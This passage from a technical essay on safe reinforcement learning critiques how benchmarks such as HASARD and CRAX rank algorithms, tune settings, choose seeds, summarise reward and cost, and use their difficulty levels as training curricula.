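The choice of benchmark affects the ranking even more. The HASARD paper marks the best result for each task but doesn't count wins. Applying CRAX's rule to its results gives PPOPID two wins at Level 1, one at Level 2 and five at Level 3. That total of eight is twice P3O's. In three of the 18 cases, no algorithm met the budget. In CRAX, PPOPID wins only one case out of 24. Removing FOCOPS and CRPO would raise that to only two, so CRAX's larger number of algorithms doesn't explain the difference. The benchmarks also differ in their tasks, inputs, default settings and possibly their versions of P3O,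 and the published results can't separate the effects of these differences.

Averaging over levels removes information that the levels were meant to provide. CRPO's average safe percentage is 58, but it fell from 75 to 62 to 38 across the levels. PPOPID averages 79, with a drop and a recovery that were both due to near misses. Including Level 1 also raises the averages, because all eight algorithms stayed within the budget on Humanoid Height and Walker Pathway at that level, which gives each of them, including PPO, a safe percentage of at least 25 per cent there.

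Any overall score also needs a weight for each level:

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃

where s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the scores at the three levels and the weights add up to 1. Take two invented algorithms:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Equal weights | Weights 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 | 10 | 50.0 | 36.7 |
| B | 60 | 50 | 34 | 48.0 | 43.7 |

A leads if the levels count equally, and B leads if the harder levels count more. The difference between their scores is

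S_A − S_B = 30w₁ − 24w₃

so B overtakes A as soon as Level 3 has more than 1.25 times the weight of Level 1. The same thing can happen with CRAX's wins. PPOLag has two at Level 1 and PPOPID one at Level 3, so PPOPID moves ahead if a Level 3 win is worth more than two Level 1 wins.

Weighting the levels equally is also a choice, and no formula can determine which weights are right. Someone who needs a robot for a sparsely furnished warehouse should care most about the level that resembles it. A researcher looking for methods that cope with new difficulties may care mainly about Level 3, provided the scores there aren't all close to zero. Publishing the three scores separately lets readers apply their own weights.

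### Tuning on the easiest level

The algorithms in these tables all have settings that a researcher must choose, such as the learning rate. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) call an algorithm with a particular choice of settings a "fully-specified algorithm". CRAX's table ranks fully-specified algorithms, with default settings from a library for walking robots.

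Tomilin and colleagues varied these settings one at a time on Level 1 of Point Goal, Point Push and Reacher Reach, with three seeds each. The smaller clip value that helped PPOLag so much on Point Push also helped PPOPID and P3O, and raised rewards on the other two tasks. The table shows the reward after 300 million steps with the default clip value of 0.3 and with 0.1.

| Reward at Level 1 | Point Goal | Point Push | Reacher Reach |
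|---|---|---|---|
| PPOLag | 33.9 → 37.2 | 25.3 → 81.2 | 38.0 → 108.7 |
| PPOPID | 34.0 → 37.3 | 31.4 → 81.4 | 48.8 → 94.6 |
| P3O | 34.3 → 37.4 | 34.0 → 82.1 | 28.9 → 116.4 |
| FOCOPS (has no clip value) | 36.8 | 50.3 | 112.9 |

With the default clip value, FOCOPS has the highest reward on all three tasks. With a clip value of 0.1, the other three methods have higher rewards than FOCOPS on Point Goal and Point Push, and P3O also does on Reacher Reach. Their costs stayed between 22 and 26. The default was a poor choice for every method that uses clipping and had no effect on FOCOPS, so it explains at least part of FOCOPS's apparent advantage in navigation. Changing one of FOCOPS's own settings also raised its reward, from 52.8 to 71.2 in a longer test on Point Push.

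Patterson and colleagues advise researchers to check whether the best setting lies at the edge of the range they tested. Here it does, since the smallest clip value tested, 0.1, gave the highest reward in all nine cases. An even smaller value might do better. The tests also left out CRPO and PPOCost, so nobody knows how much those two would gain from tuning.

We also can't tell from the tests what a clip value of 0.1 would do at Level 3. On Point Push at that level, PPOLag earned a reward of 5.8 and FOCOPS earned 40.8. The smaller clip value roughly tripled PPOLag's reward at Level 1. The same proportional gain at Level 3 would bring it to about 19, still far behind FOCOPS. The gain could be larger or smaller, because the goal moves at Level 3 and a different clip value might work best.

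Researchers often tune on the easiest level because the runs are more likely to succeed and the differences are easier to see. If they then use the chosen settings at every level, they can bias the comparison at the harder ones. Suppose two algorithms each have two possible settings:

| Reward | Level 1 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A, setting 1 | 80 | 10 |
| A, setting 2 | 70 | 40 |
| B, setting 1 | 75 | 30 |
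| B, setting 2 | 60 | 25 |

Tuning on Level 1 selects setting 1 for both algorithms, and B then beats A at Level 3 by 30 to 10. Tuning on Level 3 selects setting 2 for A, which then beats B by 40 to 30. This could happen if setting 1 makes A explore aggressively. Aggressive exploration finds goals quickly when there are few hazards, but among many hazards it might incur so much cost that the penalty stops the robot from moving. The comparison tuned on Level 1 would then make A look unable to handle hard levels, when its low score came from a setting chosen for an easy level.

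Random variation adds another bias. If three settings are equally good, the highest of their three measured averages will on average be about 0.85 standard errors above the true value. A researcher who reports the tuning runs as the Level 1 result will therefore overstate it. The Level 3 runs are new and don't have this bias, so the drop between the levels will look larger than it is. Rerunning the chosen setting with new seeds and reporting those runs removes the bias.

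New seeds don't help if the researcher picked the wrong hyperparameter setting. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measured how much this mistake reduces performance, using DQN, a standard learning algorithm, on a set of small control tasks. The researchers ran every setting 250 times on each task, which was enough to identify the best settings. They then imitated smaller experiments by drawing a few of those runs at random and choosing the setting that looked best. With ten or fewer seeds, choosing a separate setting for each task lost several times more performance, relative to the best possible choice, than choosing one setting for all tasks.

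A researcher could apply this procedure to levels instead of tasks, tuning each algorithm on all three levels at once and keeping a single setting. Each choice would then use more data and would not depend on Level 1 alone. The setting might not be the best at any level, but the procedure would measure how well an algorithm works without being retuned for every new situation, which is often what a user needs to know.

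### Seeds at harder levels

CRAX's study of seeds also covers only Level 1. With five seeds, the half-width of the 95 per cent confidence interval there averaged 22 per cent of the mean, so a measured reward of 100 would be compatible with a true average from 78 to 122. HASARD also uses five seeds, and many of the differences between its algorithms are smaller than 22 per cent. In Remedy Rush at Level 1, for example, PPOPID scores 38.2 and P3O scores 37.9.

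The usual formula for the half-width is

h = t × s / √n

where s is the standard deviation between runs, n is the number of seeds and t is a factor that falls towards 1.96 as n grows. As a share of the mean, h increases if the mean falls and s stays the same. Suppose an algorithm's reward has a standard deviation of 12 at every level, but its mean is 60 at Level 1 and 15 at Level 3. With ten seeds, h is about 8.6 at both levels. That is 14 per cent of the mean at Level 1 and 57 per cent at Level 3.

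The spread between runs may also grow at higher levels. Tomilin and colleagues attribute the wide intervals on CRAX's hardest tasks to runs in which the agent never learns a useful policy, and such runs should be more common as difficulty rises. In the simplest model, where a share p of runs succeed and earn the same reward and the rest earn nothing, the standard deviation divided by the mean is √((1 − p)/p), which rises as p falls.

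| Runs that succeed | Standard deviation, % of mean | Half-width with 10 seeds | Seeds needed for a half-width of 22% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 24% | about 12 |
| 50% | 100% | 72% | about 80 |
| 20% | 200% | 143% | about 320 |

Real runs are less clear-cut, and the formula is only a rough guide when results fall into two groups. Even so, ten seeds may be plenty for Level 1 and far too few for a level on which half the runs fail. If only one run in five succeeds, there is an 11 per cent chance that all ten seeds will fail. With five seeds the chance is 33 per cent, and a researcher could easily conclude that the algorithm can't learn the level.

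Uncertainty shrinks again when every run fails. The safe algorithms on Spider Lift at Level 3 all earned almost no reward, so their intervals are probably very narrow, but that doesn't help rank them. Levels on which some runs succeed and others fail need the most seeds.

CRAX contains a warning about how far repeated results can differ even at Level 1. The tests of safety settings on Reacher Reach included the default settings and lasted 500 million steps, just like the main runs. Their rewards were nevertheless very different:

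| Reacher Reach, Level 1, default settings | Settings test, 3 seeds | Main results, 10 seeds |
|---|---|---|
| PPOSauté | 24.8 | 176.6 |
| P3O | 31.4 | 98.6 |
| PPOLag | 56.8 | 100.2 |
| PPOPID | 67.9 | 89.4 |
| FOCOPS | 120.7 | 149.4 |

Different seeds alone would probably make some rewards higher in the main results and others lower. All five are higher, so something else probably differed too, such as the version of the task. The difference affects the ranking because PPOSauté's only win in CRAX is on this task. With its reward from the settings test, PPOSauté would have finished last and FOCOPS would have won.

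### Summarising reward

The most thorough study of these problems is by Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then randomly drew small groups of runs, similar in size to those in a typical experiment. Scores varied widely between groups. In one case, the algorithm with the lower published score may have been the better one. The median over games, a common summary, remained quite uncertain even with 50 runs.

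"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends the interquartile mean over the mean or median. To calculate it, a researcher pools the runs from all tasks, discards the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring quarters, and averages the rest. It is less sensitive to a few extreme scores than the mean, and it varies less from one experiment to the next than the median.

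CRAX's results at Level 3 show the difference this can make. In the table, each reward is a percentage of PPO's reward on the same task, which puts the tasks on a common scale. CRAX publishes only averages over seeds, so the interquartile mean here is the mean of the middle four of the eight task averages.

| Level 3 reward, % of PPO's | Mean | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|
| FOCOPS | 57 | 31 |
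| P3O | 55 | 33 |
| CRPO | 43 | 39 |
| PPOPID | 26 | 24 |
| PPOLag | 24 | 23 |

When the algorithms are ranked by interquartile mean instead of mean, FOCOPS and CRPO swap places and P3O stays second. FOCOPS and P3O have high means because both earned more than twice PPO's reward on Point Goal, an anomaly that may come from a difference in how the runs counted reward. The interquartile mean discards these scores. It also discards CRPO's best result, on Humanoid Velocity, but CRPO still ranks first.

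A performance profile keeps more of the detail by showing, for every possible score, the share of runs that did better. At Level 3, P3O earned more than 20 per cent of PPO's reward on six tasks, while FOCOPS did so on four. But FOCOPS earned more than 50 per cent on three tasks, and P3O did so on only two. Their profiles therefore cross, because P3O is better at avoiding very low scores and FOCOPS more often gets high ones. The choice would be easy if one profile were above the other at every score.

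Agarwal and colleagues also recommend giving an interval for each summary, calculated with the stratified bootstrap. This method draws runs at random from each task's results, allowing repeats, until it has as many as in the original experiment, and then recalculates the summary. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of the recalculated summaries form the interval. For a benchmark with levels, the draws should stay within each combination of task and level, and each level should have its own interval. The method needs more than a handful of runs, since with three the intervals are too narrow.

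The same procedure can produce a distribution of ranks. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022) used 200,000 repetitions to estimate how often each algorithm would finish in each position. In CRAX, this could show that CRPO and FOCOPS each win Point Circle at Level 3 in some share of the repetitions, depending on whether CRPO's cost falls above or below 25. That would be more informative than giving FOCOPS one win and CRPO none. The procedure requires the results of individual runs, which benchmark designers could publish alongside their averages.

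### Summarising cost

Discarding extreme results makes sense for reward, but it could be dangerous for cost. If one trained robot in ten causes serious damage, the interquartile mean leaves it out. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends the same robust summaries for general use and adds worst-case measures for safety-critical tasks. One is the conditional value at risk:

CVaR_ρ = E[L | L ≥ q_ρ]

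Here L is the cost, and q_ρ is the value that a share ρ of costs fall below. With ρ = 0.9, the measure is the average cost of the worst tenth of cases. Suppose nine out of ten policies have a cost of 10 and the other has a cost of 120. The average cost is 21, within a budget of 25, but the worst tenth averages 120.

An algorithm can count as safe on average even if one of its training runs exceeds the cost limit. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which studies agents that learn from recorded data, scales cost so that the limit is 1 and marks an algorithm as safe if its average cost is no higher. On a task called DroneRun, its algorithm had a cost of 0.68 ± 1.18 over three seeds and counted as safe. Costs can't be negative, so if 1.18 is the sample standard deviation, two of the runs must have had a cost of almost zero and the third a cost of about 2.04,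 twice the limit. With six seeds, the result was 0.74 ± 0.67, still safe on average. A user who trained a single agent this way would want to know how likely it was to exceed the limit.

A constrained Markov decision process allows a policy to exceed the budget in some episodes if its average stays within the budget. Averaging over seeds combines separately trained policies, so the result can be within the budget even when some of the policies exceed it, although a safe policy doesn't protect someone using an unsafe one. Reporting the share of seeds within the budget alongside the average would reveal this.

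The cost of individual episodes can also change the order of algorithms. Sootla and colleagues, in *Sauté RL*, recorded costs during training on a navigation task with a car-like robot:

| Car Goal | Average cost | 90% of episodes at or below | 99% of episodes at or below |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 19.9 | 52 | 68 |
| Lagrangian method | 16.7 | 51 | 64 |
| PID Lagrangian method | 13.7 | 48 | 83 |
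| Lagrangian method with a CVaR limit | 1.0 | 0 | 39 |
| Sauté | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

By average cost, the PID method was safer than the unconstrained agent, but its worst episodes were worse. All five earned similar rewards, between 2.7 and 3.0. The table favours Sauté, which was designed to keep every episode within the budget, but PPOSauté's poor safety record in CRAX shows that it doesn't always succeed.

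### Reporting only some levels

Nobody appears to have counted how many papers on safe learning report only some of a benchmark's levels. The temptation is easy to see, because three levels give an algorithm three chances to come first. Suppose a new algorithm is exactly as good as its rival, and chance decides which of them scores higher at each level. The probability that the new one wins at least one level is

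1 − (1/2)³ = 7/8

A researcher who reported only the most favourable level could therefore claim an improvement seven times out of eight. If the benchmark also has eight tasks, at least one combination of task and level will almost certainly show an improvement.

CRAX's table could support several different claims, depending on which level is reported. Someone promoting PPOLag could report Level 1, where it ties for the most wins and is safe on 88 per cent of tasks. Someone promoting CRPO could choose Level 2, where it has two wins and only P3O has more. Both claims would be accurate but misleading, because neither algorithm wins anything at Level 3.

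Evidence from other benchmarks suggests that selection is a problem. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026), an audit of a benchmark for automated cyber-defence, cites earlier findings that published results in reinforcement learning depended on the seeds, the implementation and the choice of runs to report. It also cites a study that rebuilt eight attack detectors in a common framework and found that the published rankings no longer held.

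Papers may also report a single level to save computing time. The HASARD and CRAX papers give main results for every level, but most of their additional experiments use only one. CRAX's studies of seeds, settings, camera images and learning speed are all at Level 1, as are HASARD's tests of different budgets, fixed cost weights and hard constraints. This is sensible, and both papers state which level they used, but readers can easily take a finding such as "ten seeds are enough" as a fact about the whole benchmark. A small check at Level 3, with two algorithms and one or two tasks, would show whether the finding holds there.

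## Training on the levels in order

A built-in curriculum needs no new tasks, because the benchmark's own levels supply them. The researcher trains one agent in four steps:

1. Train a new agent on Level 1 for a fixed number of environment steps.
2. Keep everything it has learned, switch to Level 2 and continue training.
3. Do the same with Level 3.
4. Test the final policy on Level 3.

The researcher decides in advance when the agent will switch levels, so it moves on whether or not it has mastered the current one. In other methods, such as the one in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (2020), a teacher program chooses the next stage. Training on the levels in order is usually compared with direct training, in which another agent spends all its steps on Level 3.

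### What the agent carries over

An agent that moves to a new level can carry over more than its policy. In CRAX, PPOLag also trains one network to predict future reward and another to predict future cost, and it keeps running averages of its sensor readings to rescale its inputs. All of these can be wrong for the new level. If that level has more hazards, the cost network will underestimate cost until it has trained on enough new data, and until then the policy will learn from those underestimates.

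The penalty weight λ can also be out of date. In CRAX, PPOLag updates λ with a step size of 3, using the average cost per step, c, and the episode length, T:

λ ← max(0, λ + 3 (c − 25/T))

Cost is never negative, so λ can fall by at most 75/T in one update. Suppose an agent starts a new level with λ = 6 and then incurs no cost. λ takes at least 16 updates to return to zero in Reacher Reach, where an episode lasts 200 steps, and at least 160 in Walker Pathway, where an episode lasts 2,000 steps. If the program updates λ once per batch of about 262,000 steps, these minimums are about 4 million and 42 million steps. A λ that is too low recovers faster, because a reckless agent can incur many times the cost limit.

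PPOPID should have less trouble with old penalties. In CRAX, it multiplies the current excess cost by 10 and the accumulated excess by only 0.01, so most of its penalty depends on what the agent is doing now.

Tomilin and colleagues don't say whether they reset λ at each change of level in their CRAX curriculum runs. A reset would remove an outdated penalty, but the agent would then start every level with no penalty.

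### Why an easier start might help

A new agent incurs a lot of cost for little reward. A Lagrangian method responds by raising λ, and doing nothing can then become the best option the agent has found. On one HASARD task, a PPOPID agent first found a policy with high reward and high cost, then stopped moving, and only gradually learned to collect reward within the budget. On a harder level, an agent might take much longer to start moving again.

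Remedy Rush illustrates how much experience at earlier levels might help. At Level 3, an agent that picks up vials and harmful items at random no longer gains from collecting them once the penalty per harmful item, λ, exceeds 0.125. If the agent takes every vial it finds but only a share f of the harmful items, that threshold rises to 0.125/f. An agent that learned at Level 1 to avoid nine out of ten harmful items can therefore still gain from collecting, and so keep learning, until λ reaches 1.25, ten times the random agent's threshold.

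A curriculum might also make training itself safer. *Solving a Real-World Optimization Problem Using Proximal Policy Optimization with Curriculum Learning* (2024) argues that an agent can reuse safe policies from simpler tasks to stay safe in the intermediate stages while its skills improve.

Whether training on the levels in order works depends on how the levels differ. In Humanoid Height, a robot with its centre of mass at 1.25 metres incurs no cost at Level 1, but the same posture is 0.10 metres too high at Level 2 and 0.25 metres too high at Level 3. A curriculum moves the agent from loose limits to strict ones, so a policy that was safe at one level may not be safe at the next.

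### How an easier start can backfire

An agent trained on Spider Lift's levels in order could learn a habit that it later has to unlearn. At Level 2 it would learn to keep the robot's middle-right foot off the ground, but at Level 3 that foot is one of only two the robot may use. Skipping Level 2 might work better, since Level 3 keeps both of Level 1's bans.

Training too long on an easy level could also do harm. Toonen and Simão (2025) warn in *Making Reinforcement Learning Safer via Curriculum Learning* that an agent may overfit to an easy task and then behave unsafely on later ones. A well-trained policy usually acts less randomly than a new one, so it may also be slow to discover a strategy that only the harder level requires.

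The easier levels use up training time, even when nothing the agent learned on them is harmful. If the researcher divides the steps equally among the three levels, the curriculum agent gets a third as much practice on Level 3 as the directly trained agent.

Researchers have tested few of these explanations. HASARD examines its agents' behavior, and CRAX includes an experiment relevant to whether finding reward before penalties apply helps. The proposed effects of an outdated λ and of overfitting to easy levels are still conjectures.

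### HASARD's experiment

HASARD tests a curriculum with PPOPID on two tasks, Remedy Rush and Collateral Damage. The curriculum agent trained for 100 million steps on each level in turn, while a comparison agent trained only on Level 3, for 300 million steps. The table also includes the benchmark's main results, from agents trained only on Level 3 for 500 million steps.

| Reward at Level 3 | Remedy Rush | Collateral Damage |
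|---|---|---|
| PPOPID, curriculum, 3 × 100 million steps | 18.82 | 15.32 |
| PPOPID, direct, 300 million steps | 6.65 | 11.46 |
| PPOPID, direct, 500 million steps | 13.51 | 14.51 |
| Unconstrained PPO, direct, 500 million steps | 53.2 | 34.9 |

With the same total number of steps, the curriculum nearly tripled the reward in Remedy Rush and raised it by a third in Collateral Damage. HASARD reports that costs remained similar. Both tasks have a budget of 5, and PPOPID stayed within or close to its budgets in the paper's main results. The curriculum agents therefore probably didn't earn their extra reward by behaving less safely.

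The curriculum's gains look smaller next to the main results, which come from 500 million steps of direct training. Its advantage is 39 per cent in Remedy Rush and only 6 per cent in Collateral Damage.

This comparison favours direct training, which had two thirds more steps. In Remedy Rush, the curriculum agent still did better, with only a fifth as much practice on Level 3. But in the longer runs, the reward from direct training doubled between 300 million and 500 million steps, so it was still improving substantially at 300 million. If it kept rising at that rate, it would match the curriculum after about 650 million steps. The curriculum may therefore have reached a good policy sooner without leading to a better final policy. Longer runs of both kinds would settle this.

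HASARD reports the gains without a margin of error. CRAX's study found an uncertainty of 22 per cent with five seeds, the number HASARD usually uses. If the same uncertainty applies here, the true average in Collateral Damage could be from about 12 to 19. That range includes the 14.51 from the longer direct runs and almost reaches the 11.46 from the shorter ones. In Remedy Rush, the range would be from about 15 to 23, above both direct results. The gain in Remedy Rush is therefore probably real, while the one in Collateral Damage could be largely due to chance.

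The two tasks are also not a random sample, because the team chose them for their wide differences in score between levels. Such differences suggest that an agent can learn much more at Level 1 than by training directly at Level 3. Some other HASARD tasks had drops at least as large. PPOPID's reward at Level 1 was about three times its reward at Level 3 in both chosen tasks and in Armament Burden, and more than four times in Precipice Plunge.

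A curriculum might help less in Precipice Plunge, because walking down the Level 1 staircase gives an agent little practice in judging how far away the next pillar is. HASARD reports that PPOPID received more reward at Level 2 when its images included depth information, so judging distance seems to be part of the difficulty.

### What the HASARD agents learned

Level 3 of Remedy Rush is dark except for brief periods of light, but an agent that finds the night vision goggles can see all the time. The directly trained agent had trouble finding the goggles and moved only when the lights were on. The curriculum agent had learned to look for them on an easier level (presumably Level 2, since Level 1 has no darkness), which may explain the gain.

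This explanation is convincing because it identifies a specific skill that one agent had and the other lacked. A simple further test would be to start both agents on Level 3 already wearing the goggles. If the directly trained agent caught up, the goggles would account for the gain. If it stayed behind, the curriculum must have taught something else as well, such as how to recognise harmful items.

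The team's explanation for Collateral Damage is that training directly on Level 3 made the agent too cautious to take calculated risks with its rockets, while the curriculum let it adapt gradually. This fits the argument about early penalties, but the evidence is weaker because the gain itself is uncertain and an agent that fires rarely may be bad at aiming rather than too cautious.

### CRAX's wider test

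Tomilin and colleagues tested the curriculum in CRAX with several algorithms and on a wider range of tasks. Their chart of the outcomes gives no exact values, so the table's last column shows only the direction of the change. The rewards are PPOLag's main results with direct training, and the budget column repeats the test with unconstrained PPO.

| Task | PPOLag's reward, Level 1 | PPOLag's reward, Level 3 | Budget binds from | Effect of the curriculum |
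|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 34.3 | 7.0 | Level 1 | no gain |
| Reacher Reach | 100.2 | 18.5 | Level 1 | gain for all methods except PPOPID |
| Walker Pathway | 8,974 | 2,076 | Level 3 | gain |
| Humanoid Height | 2,793 | 1,984 | Level 2 | gain |

A large drop in reward between levels doesn't guarantee that a curriculum will help. PPOLag lost about 80 per cent of its reward between Levels 1 and 3 in both Point Goal and Reacher Reach, but the curriculum helped in Reacher Reach and not in Point Goal. It also helped in Humanoid Height, even though PPOLag's reward there fell by less than a third.

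Of these four tasks, only Point Goal adds new kinds of obstacle at higher levels. A robot that has learned to roll through the edges of hazards at Level 1 has no experience of objects that block its way. A curriculum may therefore work better when each level extends a skill from the last one.

The curriculum helped in Remedy Rush even though darkness is a new mechanic. The agent could practise with the goggles before reaching Level 3, where they were just as useful. The benefit of a curriculum may depend mainly on whether an earlier level teaches the skill that the last one requires, whatever else changes.

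The rolling robot in Point Goal has less to learn about movement than the legged robots in Walker Pathway and Humanoid Height. The legged robots can learn to move forward on levels where the safety budget doesn't restrict them, with little interference from the penalty. The gains on these two tasks fit the argument that agents should learn to earn reward before penalties discourage exploration.

Reacher Reach needs a different explanation because its budget constrains the agent even at Level 1. With four hazards instead of ten, the arm has more safe routes to its target, so an agent may learn to reach the target before it has to learn complicated detours.

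It is hard to explain why PPOPID didn't gain in Reacher Reach. It had room to improve, since its reward from training directly on Level 3 was 42.7, close to the 47.5 of P3O, which did gain. An outdated penalty is also an unlikely cause, because PPOPID's penalty depends mostly on current cost, and PPOLag benefited even though its penalty can take much longer to adjust. PPOPID is also the method that gained in both of HASARD's tests, so the lack of a gain here probably has more to do with the combination of algorithm and task than with PPOPID in general.

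CRAX normally uses more seeds than HASARD, but its default settings are a weakness. PPO-based methods receive a small entropy bonus for acting randomly, which encourages exploration. In CRAX's tests on Reacher Reach at Level 1, increasing the bonus's weight from 0.005 to 0.02 raised PPOLag's reward from 38.0 to 117.3 and PPOPID's from 48.8 to 110.5. Removing the bonus reduced FOCOPS's reward from 112.9 to 22.8.

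Exploration therefore limits reward in Reacher Reach even at the easiest level. If the curriculum helps by making good behaviour easier to discover, better settings might provide some of the same benefit without training on easier levels. Comparing the curriculum with direct training, after tuning both for Level 3, would test this.

### Starting from an agent that ignored cost

Tomilin and colleagues tested another way to let an agent find reward before penalties apply. They trained the agent with unconstrained PPO, then continued from that policy with a safe learning algorithm. The agent can already do the task when the second stage begins, and has to learn to do it safely.

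Training agents without the constraint first helped on some of the hardest tasks, which supports the idea that early penalties hold agents back. But some agents still exceeded the budget at the end of training, so learning the task without the constraint was not always a good starting point.

The size of the correction varies between tasks. PPO's cost at Level 3 is 1.5 times the budget in Walker Pathway but 7.7 times in Point Goal. In Walker Pathway, starting from PPO should resemble the curriculum, because PPO meets the budget of the first two levels anyway. In Point Goal, the agent would have to give up much of the behaviour that earned its reward.

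Some habits are also hard to correct gradually. In Point Circle at Level 3, PPO's robot follows a circle with a radius of 1.5, entirely outside the boundaries at ±0.975. A slightly smaller circle is still entirely outside. The robot has to shrink its circle to a radius of about

0.975 × √2 ≈ 1.38

before any part of it is inside. At the same speed, this would reduce its reward by 11 per cent without reducing its boundary cost at all. Small changes to the policy therefore look like a pure loss, however high the penalty is, and the robot may never try a change large enough to pay off.

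Level 1 of Point Circle doesn't have this trap, because part of the target circle is already inside the boundary and moving in even a slightly smaller circle reduces the cost. This comparison comes from the task's geometry, and CRAX's transfer runs don't test it, but it shows how an easier level could teach an agent something about safety that unconstrained training would not.

Starting from PPO has another drawback if violations during training matter, because nothing discourages them throughout the first stage. A curriculum at least applies the budget from the beginning.

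### A curriculum with shorter early stages

Toonen and Simão focused on violations during training. In their task, an agent has to reach a goal without spending too long on hazards. The budget is 5, and a path through the centre of a hazard exceeds it. They built seven versions of the task by hand, each slightly harder than the last. The versions differ mainly in where the hazards are. The observations and actions stay the same, so an agent can keep its networks when it moves to the next version.

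Their schedule spends much less time on the easy tasks than HASARD's, which divides training into equal thirds. It switches tasks after 10,000, 20,000, 40,000, 100,000, 300,000 and 700,000 steps. Later tasks get more time because they are harder, and the agent leaves each early task before its performance has levelled off.

To measure safety during training, they used constraint violation regret:

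regret = Σₖ max(0, C(πₖ) − d)

where πₖ is the policy in episode k. Three successive policies with expected costs of 20, 8 and 3 would have a regret of 15 + 3 + 0 = 18. The policy with a cost of 3 gets no credit for being below the budget, so a very cautious agent can't make up for earlier violations.

In the main comparison, six safe learning algorithms trained for a million steps with and without the curriculum. The target was the fifth task in the sequence, so the curriculum agents spent 100,000 steps on easier tasks and 900,000 on the target. Most algorithms had lower regret with the curriculum and about the same reward. Two ended with a higher cost with it, but both were already far over the budget without it.

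Most of the curriculum agents also had lower regret than unconstrained PPO. Only two of the directly trained agents did, CUP and a version of PPO that ends the episode when cost exceeds the budget. Direct training with a safe learning algorithm can therefore involve more unsafe behaviour than ignoring safety, at least until the agent has learned to avoid hazards.

PPOLag's training curves on the three hardest tasks show that the difference comes from early in training, when direct training produced a large spike in safety cost that the curriculum reduced. An unskilled agent incurs less cost when there are few hazards, and it has already learned to reach the goal by the time it trains on the harder layouts.

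Toonen and Simão tuned PPOLag's penalty settings for direct training and then used the same settings with the curriculum, so the comparison for PPOLag was, if anything, slightly unfair to the curriculum.

The agents caused less damage while learning with the curriculum, but their final policies were no better. On the hardest tasks, PPOLag's reward was slightly lower with the curriculum than without it, although the share of test episodes in which the agent reached the goal within the budget differed less. On the final task, the hardest, that share was about a fifth or less with every kind of training.

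This is consistent with HASARD's large gain in reward. For their main comparison, Toonen and Simão chose a target that they expected agents to learn without help. In HASARD's Remedy Rush, direct training was still well short of the curriculum's reward when training ended. If direct training already succeeds, a curriculum can add little to the final reward but still prevent violations during training.

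The three sets of experiments are not fully independent. Tomilin led the work on HASARD and CRAX, and Simão worked on both CRAX and the hand-made curriculum. The findings would be more secure if other groups confirmed them with other algorithms and benchmarks.

### When to use the levels as a curriculum

The best candidates for training on the levels in order are tasks on which an algorithm learns Level 1 well but makes little progress when it starts at Level 3. FOCOPS fails on Spider Lift even at Level 1, so it would have no skill to carry over to the next level. The algorithm should also learn something on the easier levels that Level 3 requires, as with the goggles in Remedy Rush.

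A researcher can quickly check whether practice at Level 2 helps at Level 3 by running the Level 1 and Level 2 policies on Level 3 without further training. If the Level 2 policy earns more reward than the Level 1 policy at a similar cost, the practice is probably useful. If the Level 2 policy incurs far more cost at Level 3 than at Level 2, the agent has learned a habit that is unsafe at Level 3. The test can miss skills that need some adjustment before they help, so a poor score suggests but doesn't prove that the curriculum will fail.

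When direct training already works in a simulator, there is little reason to spend two thirds of the steps on easier levels. There is more reason to do so with a physical robot, because a collision during training can break something. The benefit still depends on how the lower levels are made easier. Removing obstacles from a room is easy, but a lower level that only relaxes a speed limit could let the robot train at dangerous speeds from the start.

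No experiment described here compares equal-length stages with short early stages on the same task. Short early stages are a sensible starting point because they leave more time for training on the target level and give the agent less time to learn habits that suit only the easy levels. In a task like Remedy Rush, however, the early stage must last long enough for the agent to find the goggles and learn what they do.

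## Curricula that adapt to the learner

The HASARD and CRAX curricula switch levels after a fixed number of steps. An adaptive curriculum instead uses the agent's recent results to set what the agent trains on next. The program that does this, usually called the teacher, can change the task, the budget, or what happens when the agent gets into danger.

### Moving on when the agent is ready

The simplest adaptive curriculum keeps a fixed list of tasks and switches between them based on the agent's results. Toonen and Simão tested such a rule on the same hand-built tasks as their fixed schedule. Every 1,000 steps, the rule checks whether the agent completed an episode and whether its expected cost was at most βd, where d is the budget. The agent moves to the next task after passing this check a set number of times. A β above 1 gets the agent to the target task sooner, while a β below 1 makes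 it meet a stricter limit first. The rule uses expected cost rather than the cost the agent incurred, so a lucky starting position has less influence.

On the three hardest tasks, PPOLag had less constraint violation regret (the total cost above the budget during training) with this rule than with the fixed schedule or direct training. As with the fixed schedule, the improvement came from a smaller burst of cost early on, and the final reward was slightly lower than with direct training.

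This rule can leave an agent on an easy task indefinitely, because the agent may never reach the target. Most PPOLag agents reached it, but most CUP and FOCOPS agents didn't. An agent that stays on an easy task also adds little regret, so a low total could mean that it never faced the hard layouts. Toonen and Simão suggest using the times when successful agents switched tasks as a new fixed schedule, which every agent would complete.

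### Rescuing the agent before it fails

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, the task stays the same, and a teacher instead chooses how to rescue the agent, called the student. The paper compares this to teaching a child to ride a bicycle, first with training wheels and later with an adult running alongside.

Each type of rescue, or intervention, has two parts. A set of trigger states determines when the rescue happens, and a reset rule determines where the student goes next. The student's task contains unsafe states that end the episode, such as a crash, and the original problem is to maximise reward while keeping the probability of failure at or below d. With intervention i in force, the student solves a modified problem:

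maximise Vᵢ(π) subject to Fᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ and Hᵢ(π) ≤ τᵢ

Here Vᵢ is the expected reward with rescues, Fᵢ is the expected number of failures per episode, and Hᵢ is the expected number of times the student enters a trigger state. The student earns no reward on steps where it is rescued. Without the limit τᵢ, the student could learn to rely on rescues that won't be available later.

A policy that meets both limits is also safe in the original task if

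dᵢ + τᵢ ≤ d

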